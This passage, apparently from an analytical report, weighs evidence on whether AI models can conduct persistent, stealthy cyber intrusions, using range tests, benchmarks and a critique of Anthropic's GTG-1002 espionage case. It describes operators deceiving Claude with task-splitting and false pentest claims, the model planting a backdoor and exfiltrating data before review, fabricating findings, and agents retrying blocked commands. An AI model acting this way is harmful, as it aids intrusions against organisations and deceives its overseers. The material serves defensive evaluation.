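Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results also provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He thought, however, that Zero Energy may be more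 secure than many live company networks.

Haigh therefore considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), he meant especially networks that don't meet the government's security standards. He expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

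This judgement goes beyond the test because it combines AISI's results with the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many organisations maintain their systems. That knowledge is a good reason to take the judgement seriously, but the wording makes it hard to check. "A proportion" could mean one company in a hundred or one in two, and "possible – perhaps likely" doesn't correspond to a definite probability. The NCSC also has an interest in persuading organisations to improve their defences, so its caveats, which work against that interest, are somewhat more credible than its call for urgency.

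Reports of real attacks don't settle the matter. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. There may have been more of these attacks, or people may have become better at recognising AI's role or more willing to report it.

Haigh expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, to gain capabilities like Astra's during 2027. The safeguards mentioned in the caveat would then no longer protect anybody. His forecast uses AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones.

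AISI's published comparison gives a similar range. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, it would appear between March and June.

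AISI cautions against this kind of extrapolation. It measured the gap against advances up to February 2026, and could not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the American government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still trailed the leading American closed models. Preparing for 2027 is prudent, but the date remains a forecast. Zero Energy can test the forecast directly once AISI runs an open-weight model on the range.

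### Zero Energy and the six criteria

The six criteria give an uneven result when applied to Zero Energy. All the evidence has the grade "shown by an outside tester", because AISI doesn't work for OpenAI, built the range itself and reported failed and interrupted runs as well as successes. No other laboratory has yet repeated the test.

| Criterion | What happened on Zero Energy | Result |
|---|---|---|
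| Skill | Both Astra models found a route through a hardened network that nobody had planted, but it was only one network, with older patches and some protections off | Largely met |
| Complete chain | The models in effect started inside and stopped at administrative control, without taking any company files | Not met |
| Duration | The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, and nobody checked whether its access would survive restarts or password changes | Not tested |
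| Adaptation to defenders | Automatic protection was running, but nobody tried to remove the models | Not tested |
| Autonomy | People gave the models an objective and no help during the runs | Met within each run |
| Own means | AISI supplied the machines and computing power and kept the internet off | Not tested |

AISI plans to correct the router and test two starting positions separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside. If the models also succeed from outside, they will have completed the first stage of an intrusion, which is missing from the current results. To complete the last stage as well, they would have to find the company's research and copy it out of the network, as The Last Ones already requires on its much weaker network.

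## Checking for persistence, stealth and resistance to defenders

Zero Energy had no security operations team, so it did not test duration or adaptation to defenders. These two criteria separate an APT from a fast break-in. Criminals who encrypt a company's files in one night can still succeed after setting off alarms if they finish before anybody responds. Spies who want next month's emails have to keep their access, avoid attracting attention and find another way in if the defenders throw them out.

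Stealth isn't one of the six criteria, but long access usually depends on it, and stealth gets harder to maintain over time. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading defenders to the intruder, independently of the others. After 100 actions, the intruder has a 90% chance of remaining undiscovered (0.999¹⁰⁰). After 5,000 actions, the chance is below 1%. A model that goes unnoticed in a short test may therefore be far too noisy for a year-long operation.

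A proper test needs time, realistic monitoring and defenders who respond. Twenty runs of thirty days each would take 600 days one after another. Testers could run them in parallel, but each network would then need its own analysts, day and night. If the same analysts watch every run, they learn from the earlier ones, so later attacks are harder to hide. The network also needs ordinary users, because any login looks suspicious when nobody else is active. Most testers therefore measure one part of the problem at a time.

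### Whether access survives a restart

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests whether agents can keep access to an already compromised machine. The agent starts with a limited account, so the 203 tasks cover only installation and persistence. In each task, the agent has at most 40 turns to set up a harmless test program or a login so that its access outlasts the original account.

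An automatic evaluator then tries to break the access. Depending on the task, it cancels the account the agent started with, kills processes, restarts services or reboots the machine. After each disruption it issues a new random code, so an old log entry can't be mistaken for evidence that the access still works. It also checks that the operating system itself restarted the program and that the machine's legitimate services still work. The agent doesn't see these checks in advance.

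Chen and colleagues scored agents on six levels, each requiring all the earlier ones. The table shows results for the best and worst of five agents in the same framework.

| Level | What the evaluator confirms | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has written valid files | 74.9% | 47.8% |
| 2 | The system has accepted and registered them | 56.2% | 36.0% |
| 3 | The access works under normal conditions | 48.3% | 29.1% |
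| 4 | It works without the original account | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| 5 | It recovers from restarted services and killed processes | 45.8% | 28.6% |
| 6 | It returns after a reboot or similar reset | 44.8% | 28.1% |
| Success | The agent has also left legitimate services intact | 42.4% | 27.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.4% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro in 37.9% and GLM-5.2 in 31.5%. Most failures came before the disruptions began. GPT-5.6 Sol got its access working in 48.3% of tasks and still had it after the last reset in 44.8%, so it kept access in about 93% of the tasks where it had gained it. The agents often wrote a correct file but failed to get the system to use it.

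Chen and colleagues also report 44.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a different framework, Codex CLI. That figure leaves out 22 tasks that the framework's safety policy blocked in all three attempts. If those tasks count as failures, the rate is 39.9%, which is lower than the model's rate in the common framework.

All these scores follow a rule called pass@3, under which an agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three tries. If every task were equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, a pass@3 score of 42.4% would mean a success rate of only about 17% per try:

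1 − (1 − 0.168)³ ≈ 0.424

If the agent instead always solved the same tasks and always failed the others, its rate per try would be 42.4%. The real rate probably lies between these two rates, but we can't narrow it down further from the pass@3 score.

The rule overstates how well an attacker with only one chance would do, because each try in the benchmark starts on a fresh machine. On a victim's computer, a failed try can expose the intruder, as a crashed exploit can. Depending on the agent and framework, 19% to 36% of tasks failed the check for damage to the host. An APT that loses its only foothold this way may have to break in again.

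Built-in security controls made the tasks much harder. Chen and colleagues ran 128 of the tasks with and without such controls, such as rules that allow only approved software. With the controls, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 40.6% to 13.3% and Kimi K2.6's from 18.8% to 5.5%. The agents mostly treated a refusal as an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes. This suggests that they adapt poorly, although the controls were fixed in advance and no defender reacted to their actions. In a further 65 tasks that required access to other machines in a restricted network, the agents' success rates ranged from 10.8% to 29.2%.

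The scores may still understate what an attacker could do. Each task specifies how the agent must keep its access, but an intruder can choose the easiest way. The agents did much better when the machine showed them at once whether something had worked, with average success rates of 40% to 47.5% in four of the seven categories. In the two hardest categories, where feedback came late or indirectly, the averages were below 20%. The limit of forty turns is also tight, and the five agents did not include GPT-6 Astra or its successor.

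An agent that reaches the sixth level has shown persistence in the ATT&CK sense, which earns the grade "shown by an outside tester". But the evaluator compresses the restarts and cancelled accounts of a long intrusion into one session, so the agent doesn't have to return weeks later, keep track of its goal and continue collecting data.

### Moving through a network with and without a plan

APT1 spent most of its time moving around inside its victims' networks. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026), from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, tests five models at this stage. Each model was given a foothold in a simulated company network and asked to reach a protected file on another machine. The simpler scenario has nine steps, while the harder one has ten and leads through several machines.

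The testers compared three modes. In the expert-plan mode, the model follows a list of steps and knows how the testers will check each one. In the self-planned mode, it divides the objective into steps itself. In the fully autonomous mode, it gets only the objective and its starting point, and has to explore the network before it can plan. A second copy of the same model judges whether each step has succeeded. The table shows completed steps out of planned steps.

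| Model | Simpler: expert plan | Simpler: self-planned | Simpler: autonomous | Harder: expert plan | Harder: self-planned | Harder: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
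| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

No model finished the harder scenario, even with the expert plan, but the plan helped most models a great deal. Who wrote the plan therefore matters as much as the score when judging a claim about autonomy. A developer could truthfully report that a model carried out all nine steps by itself without mentioning that a person had written those steps.

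The fractions aren't comparable across the three modes, because in two of them the model decides how many steps there are. They also don't show which models reached the goal. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 steps and read the protected file by another route after failing to get the administrator's password. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 in the autonomous mode, but the steps it missed included access to the final target. Every figure is the best of several runs, which Mamun and colleagues describe as an upper bound.

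However, the token budgets were small. The largest run used 1.25 million tokens, less than 2% of what GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on Zero Energy. All five models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026.

The logs are more useful than the scores for judging stealth. One model needed nine attempts to install a remote-control program. Others spent tens of minutes repeating a step that never worked, or carried on as if they had a valid password and then failed to log in. Each of these attempts leaves a record that a security team could notice. Mamun and colleagues say that the agents' traces match things that standard monitoring tools look for, but leave measuring detectability to future work.

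### Booz Allen's index and the 95% claim

Booz Allen, an American contractor for defence and security agencies, tested more recent models in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It ranked 18 American and Chinese models on its Cyber Weapon Index, the average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software. The other measures how far it gets through seven stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to control of the network, with and without a stolen login. Each model gave commands to an attacking machine without any further framework. The testers judged progress from network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a model couldn't earn points by claiming success.

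Claude Mythos came first among the 18 models in Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), with 80 points to Grok-4.5's 49. It gained administrative control in every attempt when given a stolen login, and it was the only model to succeed without one. Booz Allen says that only one of the 18 models can execute the full chain, but also that four reached full control. Both can be true if the other three succeeded only with a stolen login or only in some attempts, but the report doesn't give the number of attempts. The update of 28 October covers 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 now leads, with full control in every attempt, both with and without a stolen login.

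Averaging the two scores can hide how far a model got into the network, which is the result that matters for an APT. Nemotron-Ultra ranks above DeepSeek V4-Pro, 33 to 23, because it is better at finding flaws. But it only established a foothold, while DeepSeek V4-Pro moved on to other machines. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" but describes no defender who blocked or removed a model. It used the sensors to score the attack. A stable foothold is one of the seven stages, but the published method mentions no restart or password change to test whether the foothold lasts.

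The same report claims, in one sentence, that coordinated "counter-AI playbooks" cut attackers' success by more than 95%. These playbooks place decoys in a network, such as false passwords, files and services, and connect them to automatic responses. Booz Allen launched a product that does this, Vellox Labs Guile, in the press release that announced the report (Booz Allen, 2026). The product page advertises a "95% reduction in attacker success" (Booz Allen, *Vellox Labs Guile*).

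Booz Allen discloses some of the method in an article by Sant-Miller, in *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the company's new name for AI. The testers ran automated attackers, built on several models and frameworks, for two hours each. An attack counted as successful if it gained total access, compromised its target or stole the data it was after. They compared attacks on a network without decoys to attacks on networks with increasingly elaborate decoys. The figure of more than 95% is for the strongest configuration.

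Sant-Miller doesn't give the number of runs, the success rate without decoys or the names of the models. A fall from 60% to 3% and a fall from 10% to 0.5% are both reductions of 95%, but they mean very different things to a defender. The number of runs matters too, because even if none of 20 attacks succeeded against the decoys, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%. Choosing the best of several configurations after the test also tends to exaggerate the effect. According to the article's summary line, the decoys reduced "attacker coverage", which could be a different measure from success.

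The time limit may matter most, because a decoy that wastes ninety minutes of a two-hour attack can turn a success into a failure without stopping the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took more than 15 hours on Zero Energy, and an APT has months. The result would be more convincing if the attackers had been able to continue until they succeeded, gave up or lost access. However, the article reports that the decoys triggered automatic containment within seconds in live tests, which is closer to a real defence than delay alone.

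The 95% figure is therefore graded "asserted" on the four-grade scale. The idea behind it has some support from another security company, Horizon3, whose *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) covers 21 models and 10,962 decisions by AI attackers. Horizon3 found that models may recognise a trap and still trigger it. Decisions within one attack depend on each other, so the evidence is weaker than the number of decisions suggests. But if the finding holds, current models lack a kind of caution that a long operation requires.

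### Why "undetected" depends on who is looking

An attack can leave clear traces and still go undiscovered because nobody recorded, kept or read them. To measure how much this matters, Wang, Li and colleagues (*APTInvestBench*, 2026) reconstructed 56 attacks from published APT reports and generated 16.4 million log records, fewer than 0.07% of them from the attacks. They then removed some of the logs to imitate different security operations teams and checked which of the attacker's actions the remaining records could prove. The table shows the results for the ten attacks in their main study.

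| Logs available to the investigator | Attack actions that the logs can prove |
|---|---|
| All logs | 97.3% |
| All logs, but only a sample of the records | 94.7% |
| Only logs from the machines themselves | 85.3% |
| All logs, minus records removed to hide a chosen action | 85.3% |
| All logs, but deleted after limited periods | 65.3% |
| Only logs of network traffic | 37.3% |

The attacks are the same in every row, but a defender with only network logs could miss most of what a defender with all logs can prove. A report that a model "went undetected" is therefore incomplete unless it describes the monitoring.

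Having the logs is necessary but not sufficient. Wang and colleagues gave 11 AI models three leads, two of them false, and let them search the logs. On average across all the log settings, the models gathered sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could prove. In their final reports, they cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%, sometimes leaving out the right records after finding them.

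Individual models varied widely around the average. With all logs available, GPT-6 Astra gathered enough evidence for 80.3% of the provable actions and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%. The searches that the testers prescribed at the start would alone have yielded enough evidence for 16.4%.

The 44.3% is a share of the actions within an attack, and the investigators already had a genuine lead, so it doesn't mean that attackers escape detection in the other 55.7% of cases. One proven action can be enough to start removing an intruder. But removal works only if the defenders find every way back in, and APT1 placed several backdoors in each network for this reason. An investigator who misses half of the actions might evict such a group and see it return the next day.

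An investigator also finds different actions depending on which logs are available. When the models had only the logs from the machines, the overall share of actions with sufficient citations fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But the models no longer cited sufficient evidence for 35.5% of the actions they had proved with all the logs, even though that evidence was still available. They found other actions instead. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because the models investigated each setting in a separate run.

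APTInvestBench is a limited guide to real defence because its logs are artificial, its investigators are AI agents, and they begin only after the attack is over. An intruder is more worried about a team that notices something and acts in time, and that team has to find the attack among its alerts. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a real security operations centre in which only 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks. An intruder who sets off an alert there may still go undetected, because analysts have thousands of others to read.

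"Undetected" can mean that no alarm went off, that nobody reacted to an alarm, or that investigators found nothing afterwards. Only the last is strong evidence of stealth, and only if the investigators had good logs and knew there was something to find. A developer that claims stealth should say which meaning it intends, what the defenders recorded, how many alerts they normally receive and how long they searched.

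### Tests that include defenders

Testers began adding defenders to ranges in 2026. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published that April, describes an AI attacker modelled on an APT and compares its performance on a range without opposition and on one where AI defenders change the network during the attack. This is the right kind of comparison for adaptation, because any difference in the score comes from the opposition. To meet the criterion, the attacker would also have to lose its access and regain it, and the overall score doesn't show whether it did.

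How much such a result shows depends on the defender. AI defenders can work through every run at low cost and don't get tired, but results on APTInvestBench suggest that many of them would overlook a large part of an intrusion. Outlasting a weak AI defender therefore does not show that a model could outlast an experienced human team. Testers could run a few of the same attacks against human analysts and compare the outcomes.

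Evaluators can also review the attacker's record afterwards, which takes less work. *StealthBench* (July 2026) uses a language model to judge how stealthily an agent worked, based on everything it did during the run. The paper calls stealth "the missing evaluation axis" because existing benchmarks score what agents achieve and not how they achieve it. This method can compare two agents on the same task, but it can't establish that a particular security team would have missed either of them, because the judgment is based on the attacker's full record and the team has only its own logs.

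Testers can also penalise a model for setting off alarms, which AISI had not yet done on its ranges as of July. The simplest rule would end a run at the first serious alert. If a model reaches its goal in 60% of runs but sets off such an alert in three quarters of those, its score would fall to 15%. For this to be a fair test, the range's alerts have to match real monitoring. If every unusual login raises an alert, even a careful human intruder would fail, and if hardly anything does, the penalty will have little effect on scores.

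## The GTG-1002 campaign and the limits of a report from one source

Real intrusions involve real defenders, but outsiders have to rely on accounts from whoever saw the attack. Only one company has described what it saw of the GTG-1002 campaign, the best-known case of espionage with a language model.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations: large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and, in a shorter summary, judges "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over ten days, the company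 mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

### What the model did and what people decided

The operators built an agent framework around Claude Code. It split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, gave them to separate sessions of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

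| Phase | Claude's work | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Almost none | Chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks and services of several targets at once | Set the task |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Passwords and lateral movement | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the login details and authorised their use on sensitive systems |
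| Data collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take in the end |
| Documentation | Recorded each step so that work could resume later | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If "campaign" means the attack on a single target, people could have made up to 180 such decisions across 30 targets, though most attacks failed and may have ended before the later decisions.

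Human approval didn't always come before the harm. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude created a backdoor account and downloaded the results between two human decisions, before anyone reviewed its findings.

It is also unclear why the operation included human approvals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). But a spy agency might insist on approving each break-in even if its software could manage alone, because a mistake can cause a diplomatic incident. The approvals show that people controlled this operation, but they don't show whether the model would have failed without human control.

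### What "80 to 90 percent" could mean

Anthropic's best-known claim is that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. Any such percentage depends on how work is measured. Suppose an intrusion consists of 1,000 actions and takes 600 minutes. Five of the actions are human decisions about whether to proceed, and people spend 100 minutes reading the model's findings and making those decisions. The model then did 99.5% of the work measured by actions, but about 83% measured by time.

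| Unit | Model | People | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 995 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Minutes | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Decisions to proceed | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Minutes, including 80 hours to build the framework | 500 | 4,900 | 9% |

All four percentages describe the same invented attack. The last one understates the model's share if the operators reuse the framework, because over 30 such intrusions the model's share of the time would rise to 66%. The count of actions is the easiest to inflate. If the model repeated a failed login 1,000 more times, its share would rise from 99.5% to 99.75% without advancing the attack.

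Anthropic bases its estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", which suggests it looked mainly at traffic to its model. It published no formula or counts. It has also described the percentage in different ways. In the full report, it is a share of "tactical" work, which excludes choosing targets and probably building the framework. In the summary, it is a share of the whole campaign. Graham told the hearing that it was a share of work that had previously required humans, and wrote in his prepared statement that Claude had automated 80–90% of the campaign's tasks.

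Graham's prepared statement comes closest to naming a unit, the task, but he doesn't define it. Scanning one company's network could count as one task or several hundred. He also gives a preliminary estimate that the group used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. That is easier to picture, but he doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at it.

Two examples in the full report allow a rough check of Anthropic's 80–90% estimate. In the first, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes on the review. In the second, the database theft, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shorter times go with the person's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, Claude's share of the total time is about 95–97% in both examples. This is higher than Anthropic's estimate,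 so the estimate probably includes human work beyond these approvals, such as starting the campaigns, but the company doesn't list that work.

Anthropic also argues that the speed of the operation proves the model was working autonomously. At the operation's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second in its summary and corrected this a day later. At two requests per second, 5,000 requests take about 42 minutes, and an ordinary script or a few dozen sessions started by hand can be just as fast. To show that the model chose the requests, Anthropic would have to publish at least part of the sessions.

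### Results that the model invented

Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This obstacle is more serious when the result is hard to check. A program can test a password in a second, so invented passwords do an attacker little harm, apart from causing failed logins that a security team might notice. Checking whether a stolen document is really secret, or whether the model has overlooked a better one, is much harder because it takes someone who knows the subject. An espionage group would therefore save less labour on judging what it had stolen than on getting in.

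The invented results also affect Anthropic's own evidence. The company sees what people and programs send to Claude and what Claude sends back. If Claude reported a successful break-in, that report could be invented. Raw output from the attack tools would be better evidence, and confirmation from the victim would be better still. Anthropic says its investigation "validated" a handful of intrusions, but it doesn't say whether it used the tool output, the victims' help or something else.

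### The objections

The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations therefore can't find out whether the same group attacked them. He contrasts the report with a recent publication on Chinese espionage by American and allied cyber agencies, which included detailed indicators. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn and found little of Anthropic's information verifiable. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical details.

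Anthropic replies that it shared the indicators privately. Graham testified that the company had collected them and taken steps to pass them to partners, including other AI developers with which it has agreements to share threat information. This helps those partners find the same group on their own services, but other companies don't benefit and the public still has no indicators to check.

Publishing the indicators might have helped less than the critics assumed. The group mostly used open-source tools, and the file fingerprints of those tools would also match copies used by many legitimate testers. The addresses of the group's servers would have been more useful, since a victim could have searched old logs for them.

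Another objection, made by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, was that the attackers weren't inventing anything and that existing defences would probably detect their tools. Anthropic agrees with much of this. Its report describes an operation that relied overwhelmingly on standard tools, and Graham testified that the operation produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The two sides disagree about what this implies. APT1 also relied on public tools and ordinary commands, and it still stole data for years. The use of familiar tools is a good reason for defenders not to panic, but it doesn't contradict a claim about who or what was operating them.

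In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubts that models give attackers what they want 90% of the time while everyone else has to cope with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. This misreads the percentage, because Anthropic claimed that the model did up to 90% of the work, not that 90% of its attempts succeeded. Most of the intrusions failed, but an attacker with 30 targets can tolerate a higher failure rate than a programmer with one deadline.

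The low success rate is a better argument against the campaign's importance. If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10–17% of its targets. Ars Technica asks whether people using traditional methods would have done better. Readers can't tell, because Anthropic's report doesn't compare the campaign with similar attacks by human teams. A lower success rate could still be worthwhile for attackers if the model let a small team attack many more organisations, but the same comparison would be needed to show that it did.

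Some critics attacked Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulators would stamp out open-source models. Meta released such models, so LeCun had an interest as well. Anthropic did use the case politically. Graham told Congress that the group had needed an American model because US export controls kept advanced chips from China, and he asked legislators to keep those controls. His explanation also answers the security researcher known as the Grugq, who wondered why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. The explanation suits Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, but it may still be correct.

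Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary tools. One can accept that the campaign took place and still think the report gives too little detail to show how much the model mattered.

### Why Anthropic blamed China

The first report gave no grounds for the attribution. BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* pointed this out and reported that the Chinese embassy in the United States denied involvement.

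Anthropic later gave some reasons for the attribution. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence. Graham testified that the operators also took lunch breaks, and that technical evidence from the network they used to hide their location supported the same attribution.

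These reasons differ in strength. Shared infrastructure can be strong evidence if few other groups have access to it, but outsiders can't judge the overlap without the addresses. Many countries might want to spy on technology firms and governments. Working hours are easy to fake, and several other countries share China's time zone, though the holiday narrows the possibilities somewhat. The evidence points towards China, but only Anthropic and its partners can judge whether it justifies "high confidence".

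Anthropic's wording has since become weaker. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, calls the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The company doesn't say it has changed its mind, so the phrase may just be loose writing.

The office hours also matter for the claim of autonomy. A framework that needed people only for a few decisions could have worked through lunch and the weekend, so if all activity stopped at those times, people were probably more closely involved than the 80–90% figure implies. The pattern is consistent with Anthropic's claim if only the operators' own messages stopped. A graph of Claude's requests by hour would show which happened and reveal very little to other attackers.

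### Which objections later events answered

Later evidence mostly removed the doubt that a model could do this kind of work. At the December hearing, the security investor Michael Coates cited a new Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. The researchers were not attackers, so Tentler's "everyone else" could get such results too. Results on the ranges described earlier show even faster progress in 2026.

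Evidence from real attacks followed in July 2026, when SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* reported that the security company Hunt.io had found 13 servers belonging to a different espionage campaign. The attackers had used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model, and the servers held stolen source code and the operators' logs. This evidence came from the attackers' machines, not from an AI developer. Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* reports that Google has also described China-linked groups that use agents for large parts of their intrusions.

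All of this makes Anthropic's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Most of the evidence concerns newer models. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, completed on average only half the steps of an attack on AISI's weakly defended company network. That result is easier to reconcile with a campaign in which people made the main decisions and most attacks failed than with one in which a model broke into major companies reliably and alone.

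Anthropic has also improved its reporting. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise and that security experts largely applauded it. The report covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so it doesn't supply the indicators missing for GTG-1002, but it shows that an AI developer can publish such details. According to Anthropic, the operating model of the 2025 campaign has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

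The objections to the percentage still stand because Anthropic has not published the counts behind it, its definition of a task, or a log of what people did. The study of 832 banned accounts added a count of GTG-1002's techniques, but no evidence from outside the company.

### Repetition is not confirmation

Many respectable sources mention GTG-1002, which can make the case look better supported than it is. In November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Its letter describes the campaign in detail, but 11 of its 12 footnotes cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article published the same day as the report.

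MITRE ATT&CK also has an entry for the campaign. It attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording, and lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. All of them cite the same reference, and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. The entry is useful for comparing GTG-1002 with other campaigns, but MITRE catalogues published reports, so the entry doesn't mean that MITRE investigated the attack.

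The claim also grew as people repeated it. Anthropic wrote of an attack "largely executed without human intervention". Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) called it what Anthropic "says is the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack". In a written statement for the hearing, Coates placed multiple targets in the United States, and Representative Seth Magaziner spoke there of an attack "against our country". Neither Anthropic's report nor Graham's prepared statement, which refers to "foreign governments and global companies", gives the targeted companies' locations.

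Graham testified under oath, and a false statement could have legal consequences, so his testimony is a reason to trust Anthropic's honesty a little more. But he was reporting the findings of his own company's investigation, so it isn't a second source.

As of December 2026, no victim is known to have come forward, and no outside investigator is known to have published matching traces. The victims may have good reasons to stay silent, such as lawsuits or the secrecy of government networks. The partners who received the indicators haven't publicly contradicted Anthropic, but they may have found nothing or agreed to keep quiet.

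An earlier case shows what a second set of records could add. In October 2025, the security company Volexity published indicators for a group it calls UTA0388 and concluded with high confidence that the group used language models. It based this on the group's nonsensical decisions, the pace of its work and the variety of its campaigns, and admitted that no single clue could prove it. Volexity had to infer that a model was used from evidence of the attacks, while Anthropic had records of the model's use but less direct evidence of the attacks. An investigator with both could match the time of a command in Claude's session to the time a victim's log recorded it.

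### GTG-1002 and the six criteria

A fair assessment has to distinguish the human group from the model. The group may well have been an APT that used Claude as one of its tools.

| Criterion | What Anthropic reported about the model | What the human group supplied | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | It found flaws and wrote exploits with familiar methods, and a few attacks on major organisations succeeded | The framework and the standard tools | Partly met; the strength of the defences is unknown |
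| Complete chain | It worked at every stage from reconnaissance to data theft in a few cases | The targets and approval to go on | Met only with human decisions |
| Duration | It resumed work across sessions over several days | Apparently, other teams that took over the access | Not shown |
| Adaptation to defenders | It adjusted its next steps to what it found, but the report describes no victim that tried to remove it | Ways around Anthropic's own detection | Not shown |
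| Autonomy | It did most of the work between decisions | Four to six critical decisions per campaign | Not met |
| Own means | None | Accounts, servers and a network that hid their location | Not met |

The campaign was particularly short for an APT. Anthropic detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, then investigated for ten days while banning accounts. It could observe little more than three weeks of activity, compared with an average of almost a year for APT1. If other teams did take over, the intrusions may have lasted much longer, but the report contains no evidence that Claude played a part in that later activity.

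Of the four meanings of the claim, GTG-1002 fits the directed operator. The evidence that Claude worked this way is graded "shown by the developer", because Anthropic investigated the case and described its findings in some detail. The 80–90% figure is only "asserted", since nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce it. The attribution was also "asserted" in November 2025. Anthropic later gave reasons that bring it just into the next grade, though the underlying evidence remains private.

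## Attacks run with agent frameworks in 2026, and what investigators could confirm

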